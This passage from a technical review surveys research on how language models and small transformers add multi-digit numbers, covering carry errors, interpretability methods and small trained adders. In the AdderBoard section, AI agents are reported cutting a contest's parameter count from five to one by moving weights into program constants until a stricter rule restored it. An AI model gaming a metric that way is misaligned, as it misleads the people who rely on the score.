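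| Type of sum | Example | One-column rule | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

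The models had trouble exactly where the rule predicts, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models look ahead only one column. But the models did much better than guessing. Always or never carrying in unclear cases could raise the score in one of the last two rows but would lower it equally in the other. Averaged over both rows, the models got between about 72% and 87% right, so they must have used the units to some extent.

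The models' overall accuracy leads to the same conclusion. The rule, which Baeumel and colleagues describe as an upper limit on performance, gets 95% of first digits right on random digits, but Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%. A better description is that the models always use the next column and use the one after it unreliably.

Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and got at least 99% right in every row. With six-digit numbers it has to write two tokens, and the trouble with carries returned at the boundary between them. Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. It got the last digit of the first token right in 79% of sums with no carry, in 67% when the next column produced a carry, and in 48% when the carry came from further right. Since it also made errors in sums with no carry, limited lookahead wasn't its only problem.

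The next column predicts the carry less reliably when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so a column sum of 7, 8 or 9 may or may not produce a carry. If all column sums are equally likely, the rule's predicted accuracy on the first digit falls from 97.4% for two numbers to 87.8% for four and 55.5% for ten. The single-digit models' accuracy was close to these predictions, but fell below them with eight to ten numbers.

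#### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain carry errors differently. They propose that the model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential. In 147 + 255, the digits to the right of the hundreds add up to 47 + 55 = 102, so the potential at the hundreds is 102/100 = 1.02. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the estimate is slightly too low, say 0.99, the model misses the carry.

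With normally distributed noise of size σ, and δ for the part of the potential after the decimal point, the chance of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should therefore be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is close to a half. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The formula fitted the error rates well (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. It doesn't seem to apply to all arithmetic, however. *Close enough?* (2026) found that it fitted multiplication errors worse than a constant error rate did.

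For some sums the two explanations make opposite predictions. The table applies them to the first digit, borrowing the noise level from Qwen3-4B for illustration:

| Sum | Carry potential | Errors under the one-column rule | Errors under the noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 249 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 150 + 250 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

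The last row offers the clearest test, because the rule always predicts a carry when the tens sum to 10, while the noisy estimate falls exactly on the threshold. Baeumel and colleagues' models made almost no errors when the tens produced a carry, which favours the rule, but the tens can have summed to exactly 10 in only some of those 100 sums. Bie and colleagues' results for near-miss carries can't distinguish the rule from the estimate, because that category includes all four of these sums.

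Either explanation amounts to a partial procedure, because a fixed amount of noise hides the effect of distant columns, just as a short lookahead does. With noise of σ = 0.05, a model would get only about half of sums of two 16-digit numbers right. Matching Goat's 97.6% would require a σ of about 0.002, even if the model made no other mistakes.

#### Adders with a known limit

In Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments, an AI agent wrote an adder directly into the weights of a small Qwen2.5 model in ten separate sessions. Each adder got all 3,000 test sums right, with 100 sums at every length from one to 30 digits. But according to the reports of all ten sessions, the adder can fail when five to eight columns in a row each sum to 9, depending on the session.

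These adders don't look up answers, and they work at lengths the agent never tried. But they have learned only a partial procedure. They still scored perfectly on random sums, as one would expect from the calculation for limited lookahead.

### Wrong answers that look almost right

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models' addition errors tend to be in individual digits, whereas a model that handled the answer as one approximate quantity should make errors close in value. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers with a total below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single incorrect digit, often not the last one.

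This happened even though Llama 3 writes each of these answers as one token, so its output format doesn't force it to work digit by digit. GPT-4o made similar errors when adding 15 numbers. Maltoni and Ferrara proposed that their small binary adders calculate with a single internal value, but this pattern counts against the idea that large models do the same. The pattern fits carry errors well, because a carry that is off by one between the units and the tens changes the answer by 10, but an error of 200, as in 633, needs another cause.

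Some wrong answers in two-number sums are close in value to the correct one. Baeumel and colleagues report that when a model gets the first digit of 246 + 155 = 401 wrong, it tends to write 391 and not 301. They think it is keeping the numerical difference small. But column addition also gives 391 if the carry from the units is missed, so a model could make this error without any sense of the answer's size. Their other example is harder to explain as a missed carry, and there the model seems to be rounding. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that starts with 4 goes on to write 400, although the units, 6 and 2, sum to 8.

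Judging roughly from Liu and Low's scores, Goat's wrong answers to sums of two 16-digit numbers contain about two wrong digits on average, the same number as in 391. Misaligning the two numbers would have made most of the digits wrong. GPT-4's wrong answers to sums of a 16-digit and an 8-digit number contain about five wrong digits, even though the shorter number affects little more than the last eight. This fits the misalignment that Liu and Low suspected. So Goat seems to have aligned digits reliably within the trained lengths and made mostly local mistakes.

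## Small transformers trained only on addition

Goat's errors can't show how it adds, partly because nobody knows exactly what LLaMA had learned before fine-tuning. When a small transformer is trained from random weights, researchers know every sum it was trained on, and the model is small enough for them to trace much of its computation. Such models can show whether, and under what conditions, training on only questions and final answers produces a procedure.

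### Digit order and the choice of examples

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues trained a 10.6-million-parameter version of nanoGPT on sums of numbers with up to three digits. With answers written in the normal order, accuracy never reached 100%. With the digits of the answers reversed, the network went from failing to adding almost perfectly as the number of training examples rose from about 1,000 to 4,000. Adding written steps to the examples reduced the number needed further, to 1,000 for the most detailed version, but made each example much longer, so reversed answers needed the least training text overall.

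As the numbers grew from five to seven to ten digits, models trained on the normal order needed more and more examples, while those trained on the other formats needed about the same number. This suggests that models can learn addition in the normal order but need more data to do it.

The choice of sums also affected accuracy, which improved when the researchers included more short numbers and gave each number of carries an equal share of the data. If the operands are random numbers below 1,000, only about one sum in 10,000 has two one-digit operands, and sums with no carries or three carries are rarer than those with one or two.

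Another experiment removed 500 randomly chosen numbers from training, about half of all those available. With the answer's digits in the normal order, the network got 94.4% of sums containing a removed number right, compared with 93.5% of all sums. With the digits reversed, it got 100% of both. A method that only fills gaps in an addition table couldn't do this, because the rows and columns of the removed numbers are empty. But random removal leaves many nearby numbers in training, so the result is stronger evidence against looking up memorised sums than against working from similar ones.

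The same networks struggled with a length left out of training, even though they had learned the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks did much more than memorise answers but did not learn a flexible algorithm.

### A one-layer adder that looks two columns ahead

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, examined a transformer's internals and worked out most of its procedure for addition. The model had one layer and three attention heads (units that each bring in information from other tokens), and they trained it on about 1.8 million of the ten billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. It wrote its answers in the normal order, with no intermediate steps.

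The loss for each answer digit followed its own curve during training, which suggested a separate computation for each digit. To find the parts of these computations, the researchers looked at which digits each head attended to and disabled parts of the network by replacing their output with an average. The network turned out to do all the work for a digit in a single step, just before writing it. For the thousands digit, the heads divide the work as follows:

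- One head reads the thousands column and finds the last digit of its sum, ignoring carries.
- Another reads the hundreds column and finds whether it sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The remaining head reads the tens column and finds whether it sums to 10 or more.

These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez believe that the feed-forward network has memorised the correct digit for each combination, although they didn't test this. If they are right, it uses 60 memorised facts to answer billions of different sums. Disabling the head for the digit's own column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to about 0.08.

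The method is also a two-column carry rule, and as expected, it fails when a carry has to pass through more than one column. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through the tens and the hundreds. The network computes the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens columns, which both sum to 9, so it misses the carry. The researchers' pseudocode for the network gives 0 instead of 1000. They predicted this weakness from their analysis, then confirmed that the network's loss was high on such sums.

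The failure rate also fits this explanation. On random five-digit sums, a rule that uses only the next two columns to predict a carry, and predicts none when the digits in each sum to 9, should get about 1.35% of the answers wrong. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network that reproduces the earlier one, and it got 1.26% of a million sums wrong. The network therefore seems to reach its accuracy of nearly 99% by following this flawed procedure.

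### What a second layer changes

The one-layer network's training data already contained extra sums with long carry chains. Quirke and colleagues increased the share of these sums, which sped up training but did not fix that defect or change the final loss. Adding more heads to the single layer didn't help either. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each.

The researchers then trained several such networks, each on numbers of one length. They altered 60% of the training questions to make difficult cases more common, mainly by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. The networks still learned only from questions and finished answers, and they produced their answers from left to right.

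| Digits in each number | Layers | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 to 10 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 11 to 13 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

A short lookahead can't explain these scores. On random 13-digit sums, even a rule with a five-column lookahead would make about 40 mistakes per million, whereas the network made one. Quirke and colleagues also report that their networks solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, in which a carry from the units passes through nine columns.

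They derived a left-to-right form of carry-lookahead from the networks' internal activity, and it is exact for numbers of any length. It classifies each column as certain to produce a carry, certain not to, or uncertain, then uses the columns to the right to resolve the uncertain ones.

The researchers checked whether the networks use this method with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. Changing only the carry that decided an answer digit changed that digit and no others. In another test, they kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit network and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but it got every answer wrong when they kept 48 random components instead.

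An automated search found the same set of computations in all 27 accurate networks that can add, but the researchers ran the detailed patching tests on only four. They also couldn't show which component selects the column that decides a carry. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) independently found a similar division of work in other two-layer networks, with the first layer mostly adding digits and the second handling the carries.

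Small transformers trained only on addition are the best evidence that training on answers alone can teach a transformer to add in the normal order and handle carry chains of any length that occurs in its inputs. But each network handles numbers of only one fixed length, so it never has to identify which digits to add together.

### Which digits a network learns first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a 10.6-million-parameter transformer to add four numbers of up to three digits. It learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, the opposite of the order in which people learn column addition. It kept this order even when it wrote the answer in reverse. Reversed answers also slowed its learning overall, contrary to what Lee and colleagues found for two numbers.

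They explain the order in which the network learns the answer digits by how easily each can be predicted from the data. The leading digit of any one operand helps predict the leading digit of the sum, because larger numbers have larger sums. No single operand digit helps predict the other answer digits. But once the network has some idea of the carry out of a column, the digits in that column become informative. Learning the thousands digit would therefore make the hundreds digit learnable, and so on down to the units.

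To test this, the researchers replaced the correct thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits then stayed close to chance, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random answers might have disrupted learning in general, so they also tried keeping the correct answers but not training the network on the thousands digit. Accuracy on the three lower digits again stayed at chance.

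The order in which a model learns the digits depends on the kind of addition. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, and it learned the units digit much faster than the others. It learned to add digits before it learned to use carries, and it struggled most with carries that had to pass through another column. One possible reason for the difference from the four-number experiment is that two units digits can combine in only 100 ways, which a network can learn directly, while four can combine in 10,000.

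Zhao and colleagues take their result as evidence that correlations in the data, rather than the steps of a procedure, guide learning. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle what a network has learned by the end. The two-layer adders also started with only correlations between questions and answers, and they learned to carry almost perfectly. The learning order shows that networks learn long carries late, so a network may never learn to handle them if its training stops early or its data contain few of them.

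### An adder with 57 parameters

A tiny network's size alone can be enough to show that it hasn't memorised addition, whereas for a network of ten million parameters the evidence has to come from tests and analysis of its internals. The 2026 AdderBoard challenge, which Papailiopoulos maintains, is to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums. It began when he gave two AI coding agents the same task and they produced trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

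*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,000 random sums right, along with ten extra cases that include the longest carry chains. At 32 bits each, its parameters hold 1,824 bits. An answer of up to 11 digits takes about 34 bits, so the network could store the answers to at most 53 of the roughly 10²⁰ possible questions, even without storing the questions themselves.

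This rules out lookup and any case-based answering that relies on a large store of training sums. It doesn't rule out memorised digit facts, because a plain table of all 200 column-addition facts, with their carries, would fit into fewer than 900 bits. The network uses even less space by placing the ten digits at equal distances along an arc, which takes just three parameters.

#### How it handles carries

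The network reads and writes numbers starting with the units digit. It has one layer, one attention head and a feed-forward network with two hidden units, which detect carries. With only one hidden unit, it got about 60% of digits right.

Zarechnev and Claude give two different accounts of these carries. In their introduction, they describe a lookahead over the operands' digits and argue that the network can't use its earlier output. Later they write that the 57-parameter version passes carries through the digits it has already written. The later account is more plausible, because when the answer is reversed, the network can infer the carries from those digits.

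To compute 58 + 67 = 125, the network first writes 5 for the units. It can then determine whether to carry into the tens from the operand digits 8 and 7 and the written 5 alone. Adding a column's two operand digits and subtracting its answer digit gives 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. A threshold can separate these cases, so two hidden units could plausibly be enough.

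#### The curriculum

Earlier versions of the network often failed to learn. Accuracy on complete sums stayed near zero for thousands of steps and then, if training succeeded, rose suddenly. With 30% of the training sums chosen for their carries, only about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter version succeeded.

Zarechnev and Claude traced part of the problem to how they removed the difficult sums. Their program took them out once accuracy was high, but accuracy then fell, so the program put them back and the cycle repeated. They solved this by starting with 80% carry-heavy sums and reducing that share on a fixed schedule. They also began with short numbers and gradually introduced longer ones. All three runs of a 74-parameter version then succeeded.

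The three runs used the larger version and are too few to establish a success rate. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev's code repository (under the name evindor) lists one successful random seed and gives the training schedule. The share of carry-heavy sums falls from 80% to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000, and the full 60,000-step run takes about five minutes.

### What the parameter count leaves out

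In some AdderBoard entries, the designers set the weights by hand instead of training them. Papailiopoulos lists these separately, and they are much smaller:

| Network | Parameters | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude Code entry | 6,080 | Training |
| Smallest trained entry in a published copy of the AdderBoard table | 62 | Training |
| MicroAdder | 57 | Training |
| Smallest hand-set entry in the same copy | 10 | Set by hand |
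| TinyAdder | 9 | Set by hand |
| Infinity Machine's adder | 5 | Designed by an AI agent |

The smallest parameter counts depend heavily on what is counted as a parameter. *TinyAdder* admits to pushing the rules. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes. In the next session, agents reduced the count to one by moving four weights into constants in the program code. A stricter rule then restored the count to five.

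MicroAdder also benefits from AdderBoard's rules, which don't count fixed position encodings. The network has ten frozen numbers in addition to its 57 counted parameters. The contest in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* does count frozen parameters, but including these ten would bring the total to 67, which doesn't change the argument from size. A complete table of sums couldn't be hidden in the program code either, because Paradigm limits each entry to a one-megabyte file, which has room for fewer than 250,000 answers.

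The more important limit is that the designers supplied part of the procedure. In MicroAdder, as in the networks of Cho and colleagues, matching digits of the operands and the answer share a position code. Attention depends only on these codes, so the network can easily bring matching digits together. Training still had to produce suitable attention weights, a way of adding digits and a way of detecting carries. Zarechnev and Claude also arrived at the design by training larger versions, looking for patterns in their weights and building those patterns into the next version. The 57-parameter network's structure therefore includes some of what earlier versions learned.

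The format makes the task easier as well. Every number has ten digits, with zeros added where necessary, and the reversed order means the network doesn't have to work out distant carries in advance. The position codes cover only ten places, so the network can't take longer numbers. If it adds every pair of 10-digit numbers correctly, it has a full procedure for every input it can take, but ordinary text allows a much larger range.

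### From small adders to LLaMA

Training on answers alone can produce a procedure, so Goat's training method doesn't by itself imply that Goat memorised. Depth is unlikely to be an obstacle, since two layers were enough for left-to-right addition of numbers with up to 13 digits, and LLaMA has 32. But these results don't show whether a 7-billion-parameter language model learned such a procedure from Liu and Low's data, because their experiment differed from the small-transformer ones in several important ways.

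The most accurate small networks were trained on many sums with long carries, while Goat's training data probably contained very few. Goat also had to add numbers of different lengths without padding, so it had to learn which digits to pair. The argument from size doesn't apply to Goat, because it has far too many parameters.

Pretraining may also lead to a different method. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that pretrained models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, such as whether a number is even or odd. Models trained from scratch on addition used only the slowly varying patterns, which track approximate size, and were less accurate. Giving an untrained network the token representations of a pretrained one restored the accuracy. A fine-tuned LLaMA could therefore start with useful number representations that the small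 networks lacked.

Some findings carry over to pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on their four-number sums, and it also learned the higher digits first. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 1,000 sums of up to three digits. It got 34% right with direct answers in the normal order, 80.9% with reversed answers and 99.5% with detailed written steps. The normal order was therefore the hardest for a large pretrained model too, at least with so few examples.

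If Goat handles carries as the two-layer adders do, its internal activity should distinguish columns whose digits sum to exactly 9 from those with higher or lower sums. Changing a carry signal in the units column should then change the first digit of the answer if all the columns in between sum to 9, but not otherwise.

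## What is found inside pretrained and fine-tuned models

No published study seems to have examined Goat's internal activity. But researchers have examined several other models of about the same size, including Llama 2 7B, the successor to the model that Liu and Low fine-tuned. Most of them used short sums in which each number is a single token, so the model never has to pass a carry from one token to the next. The main exception is Wang and colleagues, who followed carries through long numbers in models before and after fine-tuning.

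### Probes, patching and ablation on one sum

In both 147 + 255 = 402 and 147 + 251 = 398, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 4 if the units produce a carry and 3 if they don't. A model that writes the answer one digit at a time, from left to right, predicts that first digit from a long list of numbers that its layers have computed at the equals sign. Researchers have three common ways to look for the carry in that list.

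A probe is a simple classifier used to predict the carry from the model's activity. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many sums, records the activity after a certain layer as a list of numbers, and labels each list by whether a carry enters the hundreds. If the probe then classifies new sums correctly, the activity contains information about the carry. Probing doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether the model uses that information.

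Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular piece of its internal activity to produce its answer. The researcher saves a piece of the activity from 147 + 255, such as the output of one attention head, and inserts it while the model is working on 147 + 251. If the first digit of the answer changes from 3 to 4, that piece was enough to cause the carry.

Ablation instead removes a piece by setting it to zero or to its average over many sums. If the model then starts its answer to 147 + 255 with a 3 but still gets the sum that equals 398 right, the carry depended on that piece. If nothing changes, the piece may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may supply the same information.

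### Many overlapping rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses these methods to study Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them. It uses numbers that each model represents as one token, which in Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the equals sign, and the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model's layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons (single units of a feed-forward network) in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, are enough to produce it.

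Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns. Each matching neuron makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

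Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea by ablation. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing the neurons that a particular problem should depend on also reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of other neurons. Removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy of Pythia they tested from different stages of its pretraining. On their project page, they write that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

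These results are strong evidence against lookup. There are about half a million sums with answers below 1,000, so the 3,200 neurons important for addition are too few for each sum to have its own. The case against an algorithm is weaker. A model that worked out the hundreds digit separately would have neurons that respond to results from 900 to 999, and it would also fail without them. Ablation shows that the neurons are necessary, but not how the model combines their contributions.

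Nikankin and colleagues note that human methods of addition depend on separating the digits, so a model with single-digit tokens, such as Goat, might give a different result. They also found that when Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, its matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total than when it got one right. A shortage of matching rules didn't cause the errors, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

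### Numbers on a helix

A different account starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They found that a model's activity for a number a is close to a weighted combination of these quantities:

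a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. With T = 10, the hand's position gives the last digit, and with T = 2, it shows whether the number is even. Adding the linear term a stretches the circle into a helix.

In this scheme, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 15 + 93, the angles on the circle with T = 10 are 0.5 and 0.3 of a turn. They add up to 0.8, so the last digit is 8. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 0.15 and 0.93 of a turn. They add up to 1.08 turns, so the last two digits are 08. The straight-line part is enough to distinguish 108 from 8.

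Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later feed-forward networks turn it into an answer. Patching in values calculated from the formula had most of the effect on the answer that patching in the model's own activity had. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula doesn't work just because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

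The study could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the rotation itself remains a hypothesis. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models.

This method handles the carry from units to tens automatically, because the circle with T = 100 represents the last two digits as one quantity. But a single circle for 16-digit numbers, like the single internal value in Maltoni and Ferrara's adders, would need far more precision than these networks have. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models with single-digit tokens must use additional algorithms to combine the digits.

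### Rough size and exact last digit

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does short sums. According to the summary in *Modular Arithmetic*, they found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the result and one that finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95.

A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes part of the path that computes the last digit as a lookup table. One internal feature is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers that end in 5 more likely. The model has memorised a fact about two digits, as in column addition, and can use it in any sum whose numbers end in those digits.

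The path that estimates rough size must also account for the carry. Answers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by more than 5 would select 85 or 105 instead of 95. Being within 5 is a modest requirement for two-digit numbers, but for 16-digit numbers an estimate that accurate would already contain nearly the whole answer.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues) looks for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three-digit sums, starting with sums without carries. To find the group for the units digit, for example, they selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished one pair of units digits from another.

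Patching showed that these groups affect the answer. While Llama 3 8B processed 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573. Patching one group changed only the intended digit in 51% of sums for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups are therefore only partly independent. They are also large, together containing about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B.

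The same study also patched in a units digit from a sum with a carry. In 347 + 415 = 762, the units add up to 12. Inserting their activity into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 582 if the carry moves with the digit, or to 572 if it doesn't. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so something outside these groups seems to handle carries.

Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, as Goat does. Just before writing the hundreds digit, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds and a smaller, shorter-lived one for the tens, but none for the units. Baeumel and colleagues connect this with their earlier finding that such models look only one column ahead. However, the test could have missed neurons that respond only to a carry from the units, because the data contained no carries and such neurons would have responded the same way to every pair of units digits.

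| Study | Models | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Numbers and answers of one token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Short sums, such as 36 + 59 |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit numbers, mostly without carries |
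| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | Numbers of up to 60 digits, with long carry chains |

### The attention heads that bring in the carry

Wang and colleagues tested three models that read each digit as a separate token, using pairs of nearly identical sums such as 35556 + 24442 = 59998 and 35556 + 24447 = 60003. In both sums, the three middle columns each add up to 9, so the units determine whether a carry reaches the first digit. The researchers tested one attention head at a time. They patched its activity for the deciding digit from the sum with a carry into the sum without one, and measured how much more likely the higher first digit became.

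When the column immediately to the right decided the carry, a few attention heads had a strong effect. In Mistral 7B, the strongest raised the probability of the higher digit by 52 percentage points. The largest effect fell to about 2 points when the carry had to pass through just one column whose digits add up to 9. In Llama 2 7B, it fell similarly, from 32 points to about 4.

The heads' attention patterns may explain this. As the model writes each digit of the answer, the heads attend to the two operand digits one column to the right, as the one-column carry rule requires. For longer carry chains, they should attend to the column where the carry starts, but their attention is spread unevenly over many digits.

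To test whether the models depend on these heads, Wang and colleagues took the two most influential heads for each distance and zeroed their attention to the deciding digits. The table shows the share of sums each model got right.

| Model | Distance to deciding column | Carry | No carry | Carry, two heads cut off | Carry, random heads cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 99.21% | 98.32% | 34.80% | 96.99% |
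| Mistral 7B | 4 | 29.99% | 80.24% | 24.51% | 29.46% |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 17.93% | 23.26% | 17.09% | 17.45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 91.17% | 98.09% | 17.51% | 88.92% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 48.21% | 44.23% | 42.14% | 49.21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 0.67% | 0.21% | 0.67% | 0.68% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 99.33% | 99.21% | 1.47% | 96.84% |
| Gemma 7B | 4 | 80.60% | 37.26% | 49.72% | 78.53% |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 25.17% | 26.88% | 20.64% | 25.07% |

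Gemma's fall from 99.33% to 1.47% is the clearest result. Without these two connections, the model still adds the digits correctly but leaves out the carry. In a separate check, this error accounted for 99.4% of Gemma's outputs after the ablation, and about 98% in the other two models. The ablation therefore disabled one step of column addition and left the other working. It is hard to see how a model that recalled whole answers could fail in this way.

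Gemma mostly carried whether or not a carry was coming from four columns away. It was right 80.60% of the time when one was coming, but only 37.26% of the time when none was. If both kinds of sum are equally common, Gemma gets 59% right, Mistral 55% and Llama 2 46%, which is close to guessing.

Strengthening the heads' attention to the deciding column helped only partly. At a distance of four columns, Mistral's accuracy on sums with a carry rose from 29.99% to 41.83%, but at ten columns it barely changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak attention is part of the problem and that the information itself also fades.

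They then tried correcting the models during addition. For each digit, a program worked out whether a carry was coming and either strengthened the relevant heads or cut them off. This raised Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit numbers from about 3% to 38%. The gain shows that Mistral can use a carry signal when given one, but not that it could have worked out the carries itself, since the program did that. Many of the remaining errors on long numbers came from adding digits in the wrong columns, which the correction didn't address.

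### What fine-tuning on addition changed

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 2 2B on sums and their answers. For each chain length, they generated a million sums. Of these, 30% had a carry chain, 30% had a run of columns that each add up to 9 but no carry, and the rest were random pairs. During training they scored the model only on the digits of the answer, so it got no explanation of carrying.

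After training with distances of up to ten columns, the model got almost all such sums right. It kept the heads that look one column ahead and refined them, and it also developed something new for longer chains, which depends on two heads:

- The **detection head** works while the model is still reading the second number. At each digit, it brings in the matching digit of the first number, so that both digits of the column are available in one place.
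- The **target head** works when the model writes the answer. It looks directly at the column that decides the carry, wherever that is. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, it looks at the 7, past three columns that add up to 9.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the detection head helps identify which columns add up to more than 9 and that the target head uses the result. Removing the detection head disrupted the target head's attention, which supports this explanation. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy by the distance to the column where the carry starts.

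| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 1 column | 2 columns | 4 columns | 10 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 99.67% | 91.72% |
| Without the detection head | 100% | 100% | 55.42% | 54.32% |
| Without the target head | 100% | 100% | 51.58% | 54.21% |
| Without either | 100% | 99.47% | 44.11% | 48.12% |
| Without random heads | 99.68% | 99.02% | 99.12% | 90.47% |

Short carries don't need the new heads, but accuracy on long ones falls to about half without them. Together, the two heads closely resemble the search rule of Feng and colleagues, which moves right from the current column to the first whose digits don't add up to 9. A pretrained model can therefore learn something very like carry-lookahead from finished answers alone.

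The model learned what this report earlier called a partial procedure, which works on long chains but not on chains of every length. Accuracy dropped sharply once a chain was longer than any in training, and no head still had a strong effect on those sums. The training data also included random numbers of up to 80 digits, so the limit seems to be on the length of the chain rather than the length of the number.

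Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B developed the same pair of heads, in layers 7 and 24, and got 97.27% of the ten-column carries right. This is the closest evidence on how Goat works internally. It shows that a LLaMA model can develop these heads, but not that Goat did, because the training differed. Goat was trained for one pass on a dataset with perhaps 15 runs of five or more columns that each add up to 9, whereas Wang and colleagues usually trained for six to nine passes, and more than half of their data consisted of such runs. They recommend deliberately adding rare cases to the training data instead of relying on random numbers.

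### Does fine-tuning teach addition or sharpen it?

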